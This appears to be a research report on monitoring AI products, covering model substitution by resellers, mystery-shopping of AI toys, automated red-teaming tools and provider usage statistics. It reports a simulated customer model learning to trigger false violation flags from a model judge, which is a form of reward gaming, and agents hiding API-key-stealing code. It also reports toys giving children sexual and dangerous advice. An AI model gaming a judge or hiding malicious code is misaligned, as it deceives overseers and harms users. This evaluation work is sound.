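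*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the model's output text. It looks for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two answers, so that a slight change in the model shifts the balance. A monitor can use either method to decide when to take a new fingerprint, but neither identifies the new model.

### Services that sell one model and serve another

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls it "model substitution" when a seller secretly provides a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. If a toy maker buys from such a seller, its own claim about which model the toy uses will be wrong.

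*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 resellers that offer unofficial access to well-known models, often in countries where the providers don't sell. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the resellers. Between September and December 2025, the team tested 24 endpoints at three of the services. The fingerprinting tool LLMmap matched 11 of the endpoints (46 per cent) to a model other than the advertised one, and another three gave answers unusually far from the official model's.

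The 11 mismatches vary in seriousness. Four endpoints matched another company's model, while seven matched a relative of the advertised one. In two of those seven, the match was to a larger model (GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, for example), which makes cost-cutting an unlikely motive. LLMmap may also have misidentified some models. It identified two endpoints sold as GPT-5 as GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test, which is unlikely for a model that small. The endpoints probably did differ from GPT-5 in some way, but LLMmap can only match them to models it was built to recognize.

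Zhang and colleagues also tried the methods on six endpoints whose models they knew. LLMmap wrongly flagged endpoints serving the advertised model 3 per cent of the time and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. Model equality testing wrongly flagged them about 5 per cent of the time and missed about 19 per cent of substitutions.

A fingerprint match doesn't guarantee that a model behaves normally. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint check at all three services, but its score on medical questions fell from 84 per cent at Google to about 37 per cent at the resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect the resellers had cut the model's thinking time to save money.

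Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 in 2026. They asked factual questions that the genuine model could answer and cheaper ones tended to miss, then compared the answers with fresh ones from the official APIs. Nine resellers, including seven of the ten cheapest, had at least one model that answered differently from the official version. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 results had changed, so a single audit is a weak basis for accusing a reseller. Five resellers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (word fragments) than the official API for identical requests. They may have been adding hidden instructions or inflating the count.

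| Audit | Tested | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, summer 2024 | 31 endpoints for Llama models, at nine companies | 11 differed from Meta's published model |
| Zhang and colleagues, late 2025 | 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers | 11 matched another model |
| Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | 36 endpoints at 20 resellers | 14 answered differently in the first round |

These rates can't be generalised to the whole market, because none of the samples was random. The rates also measure different things. Some of Gao and colleagues' 11 endpoints may have served the right model in quantised form.

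### From a match to the provider's logs

According to Zhang and colleagues, a fingerprint match supports a claim about which model a product uses but doesn't prove it. A complainant can use the match to decide which provider to ask first. A match to an open-weight model is less useful, because the provider may have no logs of the product.

A tester can help the model provider find the account behind a product by saying an unusual sentence to the product, such as "my purple uncle sells Tuesday soup". Speech recognition should transcribe the ordinary words correctly, and their odd order makes the sentence unlikely to appear in anyone else's conversation. The tester then gives the provider the sentence and the time it was said. If the provider finds the sentence in its logs, it can identify the account and read the system prompt, whatever name the product's maker used to sign up.

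If the provider can't find the sentence, it may still have supplied the model, because it may have deleted the text or a cloud company may hold it. The tester could get around deletion by agreeing on a time with the provider and sending the sentence again while the provider watches incoming requests.

A search like this could have shown whether FoloToy was using OpenAI's API again under another name. But only OpenAI could have run it, and according to Landymore, OpenAI did not meaningfully explain FoloToy's claim.

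## Testing products while posing as a customer

Mystery shopping means testing a product or service while posing as an ordinary customer. A tester can buy a product and talk to it without access to anyone's logs, whichever model the product uses. But testers see only their own conversations, so the results depend on what they ask and how often.

### The protocol

A tester first has to choose the products. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), PIRG bought four AI toys that cost less than $200 each. The team wanted some of the biggest names and a mix of stuffed animals and robots, with and without screens. That selection is sensible for a first look, but it can't support a claim about the whole market, since China alone has more than 1,500 AI toy companies. To estimate a market-wide failure rate, a tester would have to draw products at random from a list, such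 as one compiled by a crawler.

The tester next needs a script and a persona, which is the customer the tester pretends to be, such as a five-year-old who likes dinosaurs. PIRG's testers set the user's age to 5 on the toys with an age setting. Following a script, they asked where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags, and brought up sex, drugs and violence. They also said that the child had to leave, to see whether the toy would object.

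The testers asked about mature topics at the start of a conversation and again in conversations that lasted between ten minutes and an hour. Long conversations are worth testing because safeguards can become less reliable as an exchange grows, as OpenAI acknowledged about its own in August 2025. Length matters less for a product that doesn't retain earlier prompts. Miko 3, a small robot with a screen, seemed to retain nothing between most prompts.

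Testers also need to repeat the script, because the same toy can refuse a question once and answer it the next time. Murray and colleagues present their results as a sample of what the toys said and give no failure rates.

Answers can be hard to score. When PIRG asked the Kumma bear where to find knives, the toy suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block and added that a child should ask an adult for help. One scorer might pass that answer and another might fail it. It helps to write down what counts as a failure for a given age before the test begins, and to have two people score the answers separately.

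Testers need evidence that can support their findings when the company disputes them, so they should record the audio and note the date, time, app version, age setting and selected model. Some toys supply transcripts, but Miko 3 does not, so the testers for Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) worked from recordings of their own sessions.

Talking to the physical toy also exposes faults that a text-only test would miss. Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and began to chat about the game even with the user's age set to 5.

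### The Kumma teddy bear

Kumma cost $99, and its maker, FoloToy, gave no age range. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but the owner could choose another model on a web page.

In short conversations, the bear mostly gave a little information and then changed the subject. When testers asked about cocaine, it called it a harmful drug and suggested talking about something fun. On its default model, it also told them where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. It gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match after the testers switched it to Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral.

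Longer conversations went much worse. In one, with the bear running on GPT-4o, a researcher began with the cartoon *Peppa Pig*, moved on to ideas for a date and then mentioned "kink". The bear explained the term, listed several kinds and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In conversations of up to an hour, the bear described sex positions and introduced sexual scenarios that the researcher had not mentioned. It took about ten minutes to reach sexual topics, according to Landymore in *Another AI-Powered Children's Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations*.

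Some press coverage confused the two models. Landymore, in *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market After Getting Caught Telling Kids*, attributes the advice on finding knives and pills to Mistral, but Murray and colleagues got it from GPT-4o. The difference matters for enforcement because OpenAI could cut off access to its own models but had no control over the other one, which explained how to light a match.

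PIRG published its findings on Thursday, 13 November 2025. FoloToy had removed the bear from its website by the next day, according to a PIRG statement cited in the South China Morning Post's *Singapore firm's AI teddy bear returns after raising eyebrows over sex fetishes*. OpenAI announced within days that it had suspended FoloToy. On a Sunday, evidently 16 November, it told Fox Business for *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* that it monitors every developer who uses its API. The suspension nonetheless came only after PIRG had published.

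By 19 November FoloToy had withdrawn all its AI toys and begun an internal safety audit, its chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN (CP24, *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM*, 2025). On 24 November the company announced that it was gradually restoring sales after "a full week" of review and testing. The bear had been off sale for about ten days. R.J. Cross, one of the PIRG researchers, thought a week was a little short and said what mattered was whether the toys performed better than before.

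It is less certain which model the bear used after its return. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that FoloToy's web page for choosing a model offered GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking in the week of 24 November. Neither company would confirm that OpenAI had restored access, and Landymore could not tell which model was the default. AFP reported in *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* that on Thursday of the same week, FoloToy's website named a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by China's ByteDance. In December, Landymore wrote without the earlier caution that the bear was running GPT-5 models, but OpenAI later told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked.

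These reports don't necessarily conflict. The bear had offered a choice of models before, so Coze could have been the default and GPT-5.1 an option. Coze is also a platform for building chatbots, and a bot built there could call another company's model. The evidence shows that FoloToy advertised both Coze and GPT-5.1 within days of the bear's return, but not that either was answering children.

### The toy tests that followed

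In a follow-up published on 11 December 2025, PIRG tested Alilo's talking bunny, an $84.99 toy for children aged three and up. The conversation began with *Peppa Pig* and *The Lion King* and reached sexual topics after about 20 minutes, with more prompting than Kumma had needed. A parent who followed the common-sense advice to try a toy for 15 minutes would have found nothing wrong. PIRG recommends trying a toy for at least an hour.

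After finding a failure, testers can also ask the company about details that conversations with the product wouldn't reveal. OpenAI had told PIRG that it gives developers tools for detecting harmful content, but in the follow-up, FoloToy told the researchers that it had built its own moderation system and didn't use OpenAI's filters.

In January 2026 Common Sense Media reported on three toys: Miko 3, Bondu and Curio's Grem. Its researchers used accounts for children aged 6 to 13. In some sessions they followed set scenarios, and in others they played freely. They rated 27 per cent of the toys' outputs as unsuitable for children, including risky advice and content about self-harm and drugs.

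The overall failure rate depends on how many of the test questions probed sensitive topics, so it does not show that a child hears something unsuitable in every fourth answer. Suppose 60 per cent of the questions were probes and the toys failed 45 per cent of those. The overall rate would be 27 per cent (0.6 × 0.45) even if ordinary play never produced a bad answer.

Common Sense Media compares its test figure with a survey in which only 4 per cent of parents whose children use AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate, and concludes that the actual rate is much higher. The two percentages can't be compared, because the survey figure is a share of parents and the test figure is a share of answers. The survey is better evidence of how little parents hear, since a third of them were unsure whether the toy had ever said anything inappropriate.

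Companies don't always respond to published tests. When contacted for Education Week's *'Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies'* (2026), Curio defended its safety work, but the makers of Bondu and Miko 3 did not reply. Tests have also found problems in products other than toys. Several of the five therapist characters that PIRG and the Consumer Federation of America tested on the chatbot platform Character.AI encouraged negative attitudes toward medical professionals, according to the federation's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots*.

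### Using a model as the customer

When a product accepts typed text, one language model can pose as a customer and a second can judge the product's answers. Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) built such a system for custom GPTs in *Towards Safer Chatbots*. The system collects GPTs from OpenAI's store, writes prompts tailored to each GPT and the policy being tested, and uses a model to judge whether each answer breaks OpenAI's usage policies.

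The researchers ran the system on 782 GPTs in three categories (romance, cybersecurity and academic work), and 58.7 per cent showed signs of non-compliance. They chose categories where violations were likely, so this figure doesn't estimate the rate across the whole store. The system reached an F1 score of 0.975 when checked against answers that people had labelled by hand. F1 combines precision with the share of real violations that the judge catches, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers also found that much of the bad behaviour came from OpenAI's underlying models rather than the developers' changes. It is therefore worth putting the same questions to the plain model, because a developer isn't solely to blame for an answer that ChatGPT would also have given.

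Automated testing is harder with an agent because it can break a rule without writing anything objectionable. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a simulated flight-booking agent with eight tools and 20 rules. For example, the agent had to quote prices only in US dollars and get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking. They trained a small model to play the customer. This model saw only the agent's replies, while a separate set of checks scored the full record, including the tool calls.

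PROBE gives the model full credit the first time it triggers a particular violation in a conversation, half the second time and none after that, because a simple count of violations would teach it to trigger the same easy one repeatedly. More serious violations earn more, so one with a severity of 4 earns 4 points, then 2, then 0. The model also earns points for reaching new stages of the booking process and for sounding like a customer. Without this last reward, it wrote long messages that read like reports.

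The researchers compared the methods on 50 new scenarios of up to eight turns each. A fixed script exposed violations of one rule out of 20. A larger model with no special training exposed violations of seven, and the best trained versions exposed violations of 12. The fixed script did about as well as the trained model only when an expert had specified in advance what would trigger each rule. Training helped less on another test environment, τ-bench, where it raised the number of rules with exposed violations from two to three out of ten.

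Ordinary code checked 16 of the 20 rules, and a language model initially judged the other four. Two of the researchers labelled 208 cases by hand and agreed almost perfectly with each other, but the model agreed with them in only 39.6 per cent of cases. None of its flags for the rule about confirmation were correct. Training made this worse because the simulated customer learned to trigger false flags. One version went from 133 flagged violations of the confirmation rule to 302, and the code that later replaced the model confirmed none of them.

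Replacing the judge lowered the best result only from 12 rules to 11. The drop was small because the headline figure counts each rule once. A count of individual violations would have fallen more. Together with the F1 score of 0.975 for custom GPTs, this result suggests that a judge's accuracy on one kind of rule is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Anyone who runs an automated test should have people label a sample of its verdicts before publishing a rate.

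PROBE also relies on information that a real customer lacks. In one conversation, the customer asked for a flight without naming a departure city. The agent asked for the city but at the same time sent the search tool a request without one. Only the internal record showed the error. The researchers therefore see PROBE as a tool for the company that operates the agent.

More than 90 per cent of the agent's tool calls were flight searches. In one set of tests, it ran 461 searches, made three bookings and cancelled nothing, which left the rules that apply at payment or cancellation largely untested. A mystery shopper at a real airline would face the same problem and have to pay for the ticket.

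### How many conversations are enough

Suppose that a product fails in a fraction p of conversations and that each conversation is independent of the others. All n test conversations go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a toy fails in 2 per cent of conversations, a tester who holds 50 conversations has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of seeing the failure at least once. A tester who wants a 95 per cent chance needs 149 conversations.

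| True failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 50 conversations | Conversations needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 29 |
| 5% | 92% | 59 |
| 2% | 64% | 149 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |

If n test conversations all go well, the highest failure rate still plausible at the 95 per cent level is the p that satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Fifty clean conversations are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes 300 clean conversations, and even then a toy that holds 10,000 conversations a day could fail 100 times a day.

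Fifty new conversations without a failure would not settle Cross's question of whether Kumma had improved. If the bear failed in 2 per cent of conversations before FoloToy's audit and the audit changed nothing, there would still be a 36 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 50 conversations. Comparing products takes far more conversations. A tester needs about 1,140 with each toy to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a 2 per cent failure rate from a 4 per cent one, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A ranking based on a few afternoons of play can separate terrible toys from decent ones, but not much more.

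Independence between tests is the assumption most likely to fail. Fifty runs of one script measure that script's failure rate, not the product's. Fifty answers within one conversation are even weaker evidence, because each answer depends on the earlier ones.

Testers can save effort if they know where failures are concentrated. Suppose a toy fails in 10 per cent of hour-long conversations and never in short ones, and a fifth of children's conversations last an hour. The overall failure rate is then 2 per cent, so a tester needs 149 typical conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. A tester who holds only hour-long conversations needs 29, but the result no longer estimates how often children encounter the failure.

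### What a test costs

Testing products this way requires little spending on hardware but a lot of time. PIRG's four toys had a combined list price of $494, including the $97 Robot MINI, which could not hold an internet connection long enough for a full test. If each conversation takes an hour, 149 conversations with one toy would take one person about four weeks of full-time work.

Testers could buy ten bears for $990 and play recorded questions to all of them at once, which would cut the job to about 15 hours. They would still have to listen to or read the results. Testing text-based apps requires no hardware and no waiting for speech. PROBE used two data-centre GPUs for each training run, which is modest for the field.

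Mystery shoppers can test a product the day it goes on sale, without waiting for a complaint, but how early they catch a problem depends on their schedule. *Trouble in Toyland*, for example, is an annual report timed for the holiday shopping season, so a toy released in December could go untested for most of a year.

### Objections from the companies

Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to bring up "kink" or to ask their follow-up questions in the same way, and a toy maker could raise this as an objection. They reply that a child might pick up the word somewhere, and that the bear went on to introduce explicit ideas that they had not mentioned. This reply convincingly supports the claim that the bear's safeguards were inadequate, but it does not support any estimate of how many children heard such things. The objection does not apply to the question about knives, which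 a small child could easily ask.

Free play, as in Common Sense Media's tests, makes the prompts more natural, though an adult posing as a six-year-old may still not write as a child would. Scripts based on real children's conversations would be better, but testers would need the families' consent to use them.

Companies can also reply that they have fixed the product since the test. They may be right, because a developer can change the model or system prompt overnight without changing the toy itself. Testers therefore need to record the date and version with each result, and rerun the same script after a claimed fix. They should also add new questions, in case the developer has only blocked the published ones. The fingerprinting methods that detect a changed model can help testers decide when to retest.

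Some products are partly behind a paywall. Miko sells a subscription for $14.99 a month, and FoloToy was introducing one for $4.90. Testers can buy these subscriptions, but they should also test the free version, since it may behave differently. Some toys limit free use to 30 hours a month, so 149 hours of conversation with one of them would take five months without a subscription. Payment isn't always enough to get access. A bank's customer-service bot may be open only to account holders, and a tester who opens an account has to give a real name.

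### Test purchases and the law

Terms of service can forbid automated access or attempts to get around a product's safeguards. A company that enforces such terms can close the tester's account in the middle of a study or threaten to sue.

Public authorities in the European Union have a clearer legal basis for this kind of testing. Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020, on market surveillance, requires member states to give their authorities the power to acquire product samples under a cover identity, and to inspect and reverse-engineer them. The regulation covers toys, and the EU's AI Act extends it to AI systems. Authorities may also be able to recover the cost of testing from a company whose product breaks the rules. For services such as companion apps, Regulation 2017/2394 gives consumer protection authorities the power to make test purchases under a cover identity. Neither regulation gives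 these powers to consumer groups, journalists or universities.

Researchers who pose as customers depend largely on the goodwill of companies and prosecutors for legal protection. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has had a policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. But the policy concerns security flaws, so it may not cover testing whether an AI teddy bear talks about sex. It also doesn't prevent a company from suing.

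Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed a broader remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asking the major AI companies to commit to a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal safe harbour would be a promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research that follows agreed rules on disclosure. The technical safe harbour would protect the same researchers from account suspension, since a classifier can't easily distinguish a tester's prompts from an attacker's.

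People with bad intentions might claim to be researchers. To address this, the proposal calls for independent bodies to vet researchers and for researchers to be judged on their conduct, such as whether they report what they find and avoid harming users. Downstream products are still not fully covered, because a promise from OpenAI would not bind a toy maker, whose own terms may forbid the same test. The promise might also not help testers who pose as developers, as PIRG's researchers did when, according to da Costa, they built AI teddy bear chatbots in 15 minutes. Providers could partly fix these problems by requiring developers who use their APIs to allow good-faith testing of the products they build.

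## Usage statistics from model providers and intermediaries

Model providers and routing services handle real customers' conversations, and some of these companies publish counts of them. These statistics cover far more use than any test could, but with very little detail about each case. A mystery shopper, for example, sees only the conversations that he or she starts. Readers can learn from the statistics roughly what share of agents' actions are hard to undo, but hardly ever which products took those actions.

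### What a company can count without reading

Companies collect some usage counts to bill their customers. When the toy bear's server sends a request to a model, the provider records the account, the model, the time and the number of tokens in the request and the answer. It can also record whether the model called any tools. None of these records requires the text of the child's question, so the provider can still collect them for a customer with zero data retention.

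Token counts measure computing work better than they measure conversation, because the bear's server resends old messages with every new one. If the system prompt has 200 tokens, each message has 30, and the server sends the twelve most recent messages, the request has 560 tokens. The child's new message accounts for 30 of them, or about one in twenty.

Usage statistics often record a user's country as the billing country. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of traffic on the routing service OpenRouter, used each account's billing location because other location data is often imprecise or anonymised. The account behind a product belongs to the developer, so if a toy maker in Singapore sold talking bears in Ohio, the study would count children's conversations with the bears as coming from Singapore.

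Counting topics requires the text of requests, though no person has to read it. A program reads all or part of each request and attaches a label such as "programming" or "translation", and the company then counts the labels. What a label means depends heavily on how much of the request the program reads.

### A million tool calls

Most published usage studies cover a provider's own chat product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is more useful here because half of it is about agents that other companies built. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API in late 2025 and early 2026. For each call, Claude read the context, including the system prompt and the conversation up to that point, and judged what field the agent was working in, how risky the action was, how independently the agent was acting and whether a human was involved. Anthropic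 then automatically clustered similar actions and averaged the scores in each cluster.

The scores for risk and autonomy run from 1 to 10. An action scores 1 for risk if a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 if it could cause substantial harm. Anthropic left the levels in between to Claude's judgment and advises readers to use the scores only for comparing actions. Even some comparisons look doubtful, since retrieving patients' medical records for a user who asked for them averaged 4.4 for risk, while trading cryptocurrency autonomously for profit averaged 2.2.

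Overall, about 80 per cent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A human appeared to be involved in 73 per cent. Only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000 calls in the sample, appeared to take an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer.

The 73 per cent figure is best read as an estimate of the human oversight visible in the text of a request. When Anthropic checked Claude's judgments, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. For example, the text may include a message from a person who isn't steering the agent, because the agent is moderating that message. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, but it concedes that a customer's staff may review an agent's actions in software Anthropic cannot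 see, which would make the true share higher. A human appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67 per cent on highly complex ones.

Anthropic could not tell real actions from simulated ones. The riskiest group it lists, with an average risk score of 6.0, consists of calls in which agents hid code that steals API keys inside ordinary-looking software features. Anthropic believes that many of these calls were security evaluations. It also had no way to find out whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place.

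Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one session. Suppose an agent looks up a list of pensioners, writes a friendly message about an investment and sends it to each of them. The first two requests look harmless, and the rest look like ordinary emails. Claude can see any earlier conversation the developer includes in a request, but if the developer splits the job into separate requests, nothing in the sample links them.

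The other half of the study covers Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. The median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent run without approving each action in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent, which suggests that they were still watching. Anthropic can't produce figures like these for a customer's agent because it can't link the agent's requests into sessions. It could if developers put a session number in each request, but only for developers who did so honestly.

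### How the unit of counting changes the answer

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. These are shares of tool calls, so the share of products built on Claude that are for programmers could be different.

Suppose a provider has eleven customers. One sells a coding agent that makes 900 tool calls a day. The other ten sell toys that can look up stories and email a parent, and each of these products makes ten tool calls a day. In a random sample of the 1,000 calls, about 90 per cent will come from the coding agent, although it is one of eleven products.

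The answer changes again if the provider counts tokens or people. Suppose a coding call uses 10,000 tokens and a toy call uses 500, and three programmers use the coding agent while five children use each toy.

| Unit counted | Coding | Toys | Coding's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 9,000,000 | 50,000 | Over 99% |
| Tool calls | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Products | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| End users | 3 | 50 | 6% |

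The same arithmetic affects the safety figures. Suppose one of each toy's ten calls emails a parent, and the coding agent does nothing irreversible. Then only 1 per cent of all calls are irreversible, but ten of the eleven products take irreversible actions every day. Anthropic's 0.8 per cent is a fair estimate for tool calls, but it does not measure how many products send emails that nobody can take back. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample gives extra weight to deployments that make many calls in a row, such as agents that edit files repeatedly.

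Samples can also miss small products entirely. If the provider samples one call in a hundred, a toy that makes ten calls has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing (1 − 0.99¹⁰). A toy bear that talks but has no tools would never appear in a sample of tool calls, however many children used it.

A provider can correct for this by choosing accounts at random and then taking the same number of calls from each. It can instead keep the sample of calls and weight each one by 1/n, where n is the number of calls its product made. The weights of the 900 coding calls then add up to 1 and those of the 100 toy calls to 10, which is the right ratio of products.

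Neither correction is perfect, because the provider can identify accounts, not products. One developer may run several products from one account, and a reseller's account may carry traffic from hundreds. Equal weights also give an abandoned prototype as much influence as a toy in 100,000 homes. For questions about harm, it is usually better to count the people affected, but the provider can seldom do so because end-user identifiers are optional.

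### The view from a router

A provider's statistics cover only its own models. A routing service can compare models from many companies, including open-weight models whose makers may see none of the traffic. Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at the routing service OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens. At the time, OpenRouter offered over 300 models from more than 60 providers, and over half of its usage came from outside the United States.

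The researchers had no access to prompts or answers. Each record held the time, model, provider, token counts and speed of a request, along with details such as whether it used tools. The researchers used these records to calculate each kind of model's share of tokens over about a year ending in November 2025. Closed models from outside China averaged 70 per cent of tokens per week. The share of open-weight models grew to about a third by the end of the period. Chinese open-weight models rose from as little as 1.2 per cent in one week of late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025. DeepSeek's open-weight models handled 14.37 trillion tokens, more than those of any other developer.

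The open-weight share is probably the study's most useful result for monitoring, because it means that a large part of what developers build, at least on this router, is not covered by the monitoring that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do on their own APIs.

That third is a share of OpenRouter's traffic, not of the whole market. Aubakirova and colleagues call this traffic representative but do not compare it with traffic elsewhere. Developers choose a router partly because it lets them switch models easily, so they may well be quicker than others to try a new or cheap one. The data also exclude companies that buy directly from a provider or run open-weight models on their own machines.

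The study's topic figures are based on far less data than 100 trillion tokens. OpenRouter ran an automated classifier from Google on about 0.25 per cent of prompts and answers and gave the researchers only the resulting labels. Consistent labels began in May 2025, so they cover about half of the main study period. How the sample was selected is a bigger concern than its size, since 0.25 per cent of a billion requests is still 2.5 million. OpenRouter labels prompts only from customers who have agreed to it in exchange for a discount, so a developer with something to hide can stay out of the topic statistics by paying full price.

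The classifier also reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. A request from a product normally begins with the system prompt. If the classifier starts there too, then for the toy bear it may read "You are a friendly bear" and several lines of rules, but nothing the child said. Such a label could be quite good evidence of what a product is for, but it would be almost useless for detecting a conversation that went wrong after half an hour.

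The researchers then merged Google's detailed labels into a few broad categories. "Roleplay" included role-playing games, creative dialogue and everything that Google labels as adult content. The study found roleplay to be surprisingly popular, but the category combines fantasy adventures with sexual companion apps, which someone who wants to protect children would need to distinguish. The researchers excluded labels in which the classifier had less than 50 per cent confidence, and they omitted prompts that fitted no category from most of the analysis. Prompts from a new kind of product are especially likely to fit no category.

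### Economic reports and the customers they leave out

Anthropic also publishes the Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people do with Claude. The September 2025 edition was the first to cover API traffic. Anthropic found that coding dominated both the API and its chat service, Claude.ai, and that coding and office work made up a larger share of use on the API than on Claude.ai. Anthropic (2026) describes the API customers in this data as mostly businesses. The next edition, from January 2026, reported that their use became more concentrated in the most common tasks between August and November 2025.

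In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic found that coding was moving from Claude.ai to more automated workflows on the API. Part of that move was to Anthropic's own Claude Code, which made up a growing share of API traffic, according to the AI news site The Decoder. Anyone who treats all API use as third-party products would therefore have attributed some of Anthropic's own growth to its customers.

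Changes in these statistics over time also need careful interpretation. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that the share of automated use in the API data fell sharply between November and February, just as coding was moving into automated workflows. It attributes the apparent contradiction to a shift in how workflows are classified. The falling percentage alone might suggest that businesses were supervising their agents more closely.

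The latest edition, which Anthropic published in June 2026, treats Claude Code and direct API traffic separately. It contains less about the API than about Anthropic's own products, and its main findings on what people produce with Claude concern the chat service and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. For the API, the report shows that personal use is less common than in chat and rises at weekends.

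The report's sampling method matters more for monitoring than these results. Earlier editions relied on samples from a single week, but Anthropic now samples conversations continuously and can track use by the hour. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and fell sharply on 16 April. A one-week sample in May would have missed the surge. Anthropic could similarly detect a surge in a new kind of fraud within a day or two, if enough customers took part and the categories could capture it, though the public would have to wait for the next report.

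OpenAI's best-known usage study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), covers consumer ChatGPT accounts. It does not cover toys or other products that call OpenAI's API, or ChatGPT accounts that firms buy for their staff.

| Source | What it counts | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agent study | Tool calls on the public API | Products without tools; products on other companies' models |
| Anthropic's Economic Index, June 2026 | Conversations in its own products, and direct API traffic | Developers who reach Claude through a cloud platform |
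| Aubakirova and colleagues | Tokens sent through OpenRouter | Developers who buy directly or run models themselves |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT study | Consumer chats | All products built on the API |

A product on Amazon's Bedrock platform is missing from every row, even if it runs on Claude.

### How much providers disclose about downstream products

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, researchers and civil society groups, recommends in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (Pratt and Tanjaya) that model providers publish usage figures by country, sector (including high-risk sectors) and purpose, along with information about the applications built on their models. It suggests that the companies running the applications collect the data and the model providers combine and publish it.

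A toy maker that builds on a foundation model knows that its users are children, and the model's provider can add up figures from thousands of developers. But both have reasons to withhold data. Pratt and Tanjaya found that developers may be unable to share it because of privacy limits and worries about competitors. Providers want to protect trade secrets and avoid the lawsuits or bad publicity that disclosure could bring. With no agreed standard for who should report what, each company can also say that reporting is another company's responsibility. Pratt and Tanjaya found little evidence that providers of closed models shared usage data, though they credit Anthropic with an early example.

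*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Five of these concern usage data and seven concern impact, including whether the company names the five largest outside products that use its model. On average, companies earned 25 per cent of the points for usage data and 29 per cent for impact. None gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model.

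Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, earned all five of the index's points for usage data. Anthropic earned three, OpenAI one and Google none. OpenAI's point was for disclosing how long it keeps data, which reveals nothing about use. The index also gives points to a company that states it lacks the information and names who has it, and both Writer and IBM disclosed that their customers don't tell them how much they use the models or for what. Rewarding this is reasonable because investigators learn whom to ask next, but it means a provider can get full marks without knowing what its customers' products do.

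In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score across all 100 indicators fell to 41, from 58 in 2024. Companies became less cooperative, with 30 per cent of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74 per cent. But Wan and colleagues also made the test harder. They kept only nine indicators unchanged and added four companies, two of which tied for the lowest score, so the 17-point drop overstates the change in behaviour by an unknown amount. The scores also predate Anthropic's study of tool calls.

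### Checking the figures from outside

All these statistics come from companies that choose the questions, hold the data and benefit from reassuring answers. Anthropic does include unflattering material in its study, such as the agents that hide code for stealing keys, and acknowledges in footnotes that its figure for human involvement is probably too high. That candour is a reason to trust the company's good faith, but it doesn't let outsiders find errors that Anthropic missed.

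Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in spring 2026 in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed their own study of about 250,000 conversations. Under their contracts, Anthropic could review the work only for accuracy, user privacy, confidential information and material that might help people break its rules, so the researchers were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. The Stanford group found that people handed consequential tasks to Claude in more than half of the conversations, whereas earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves.

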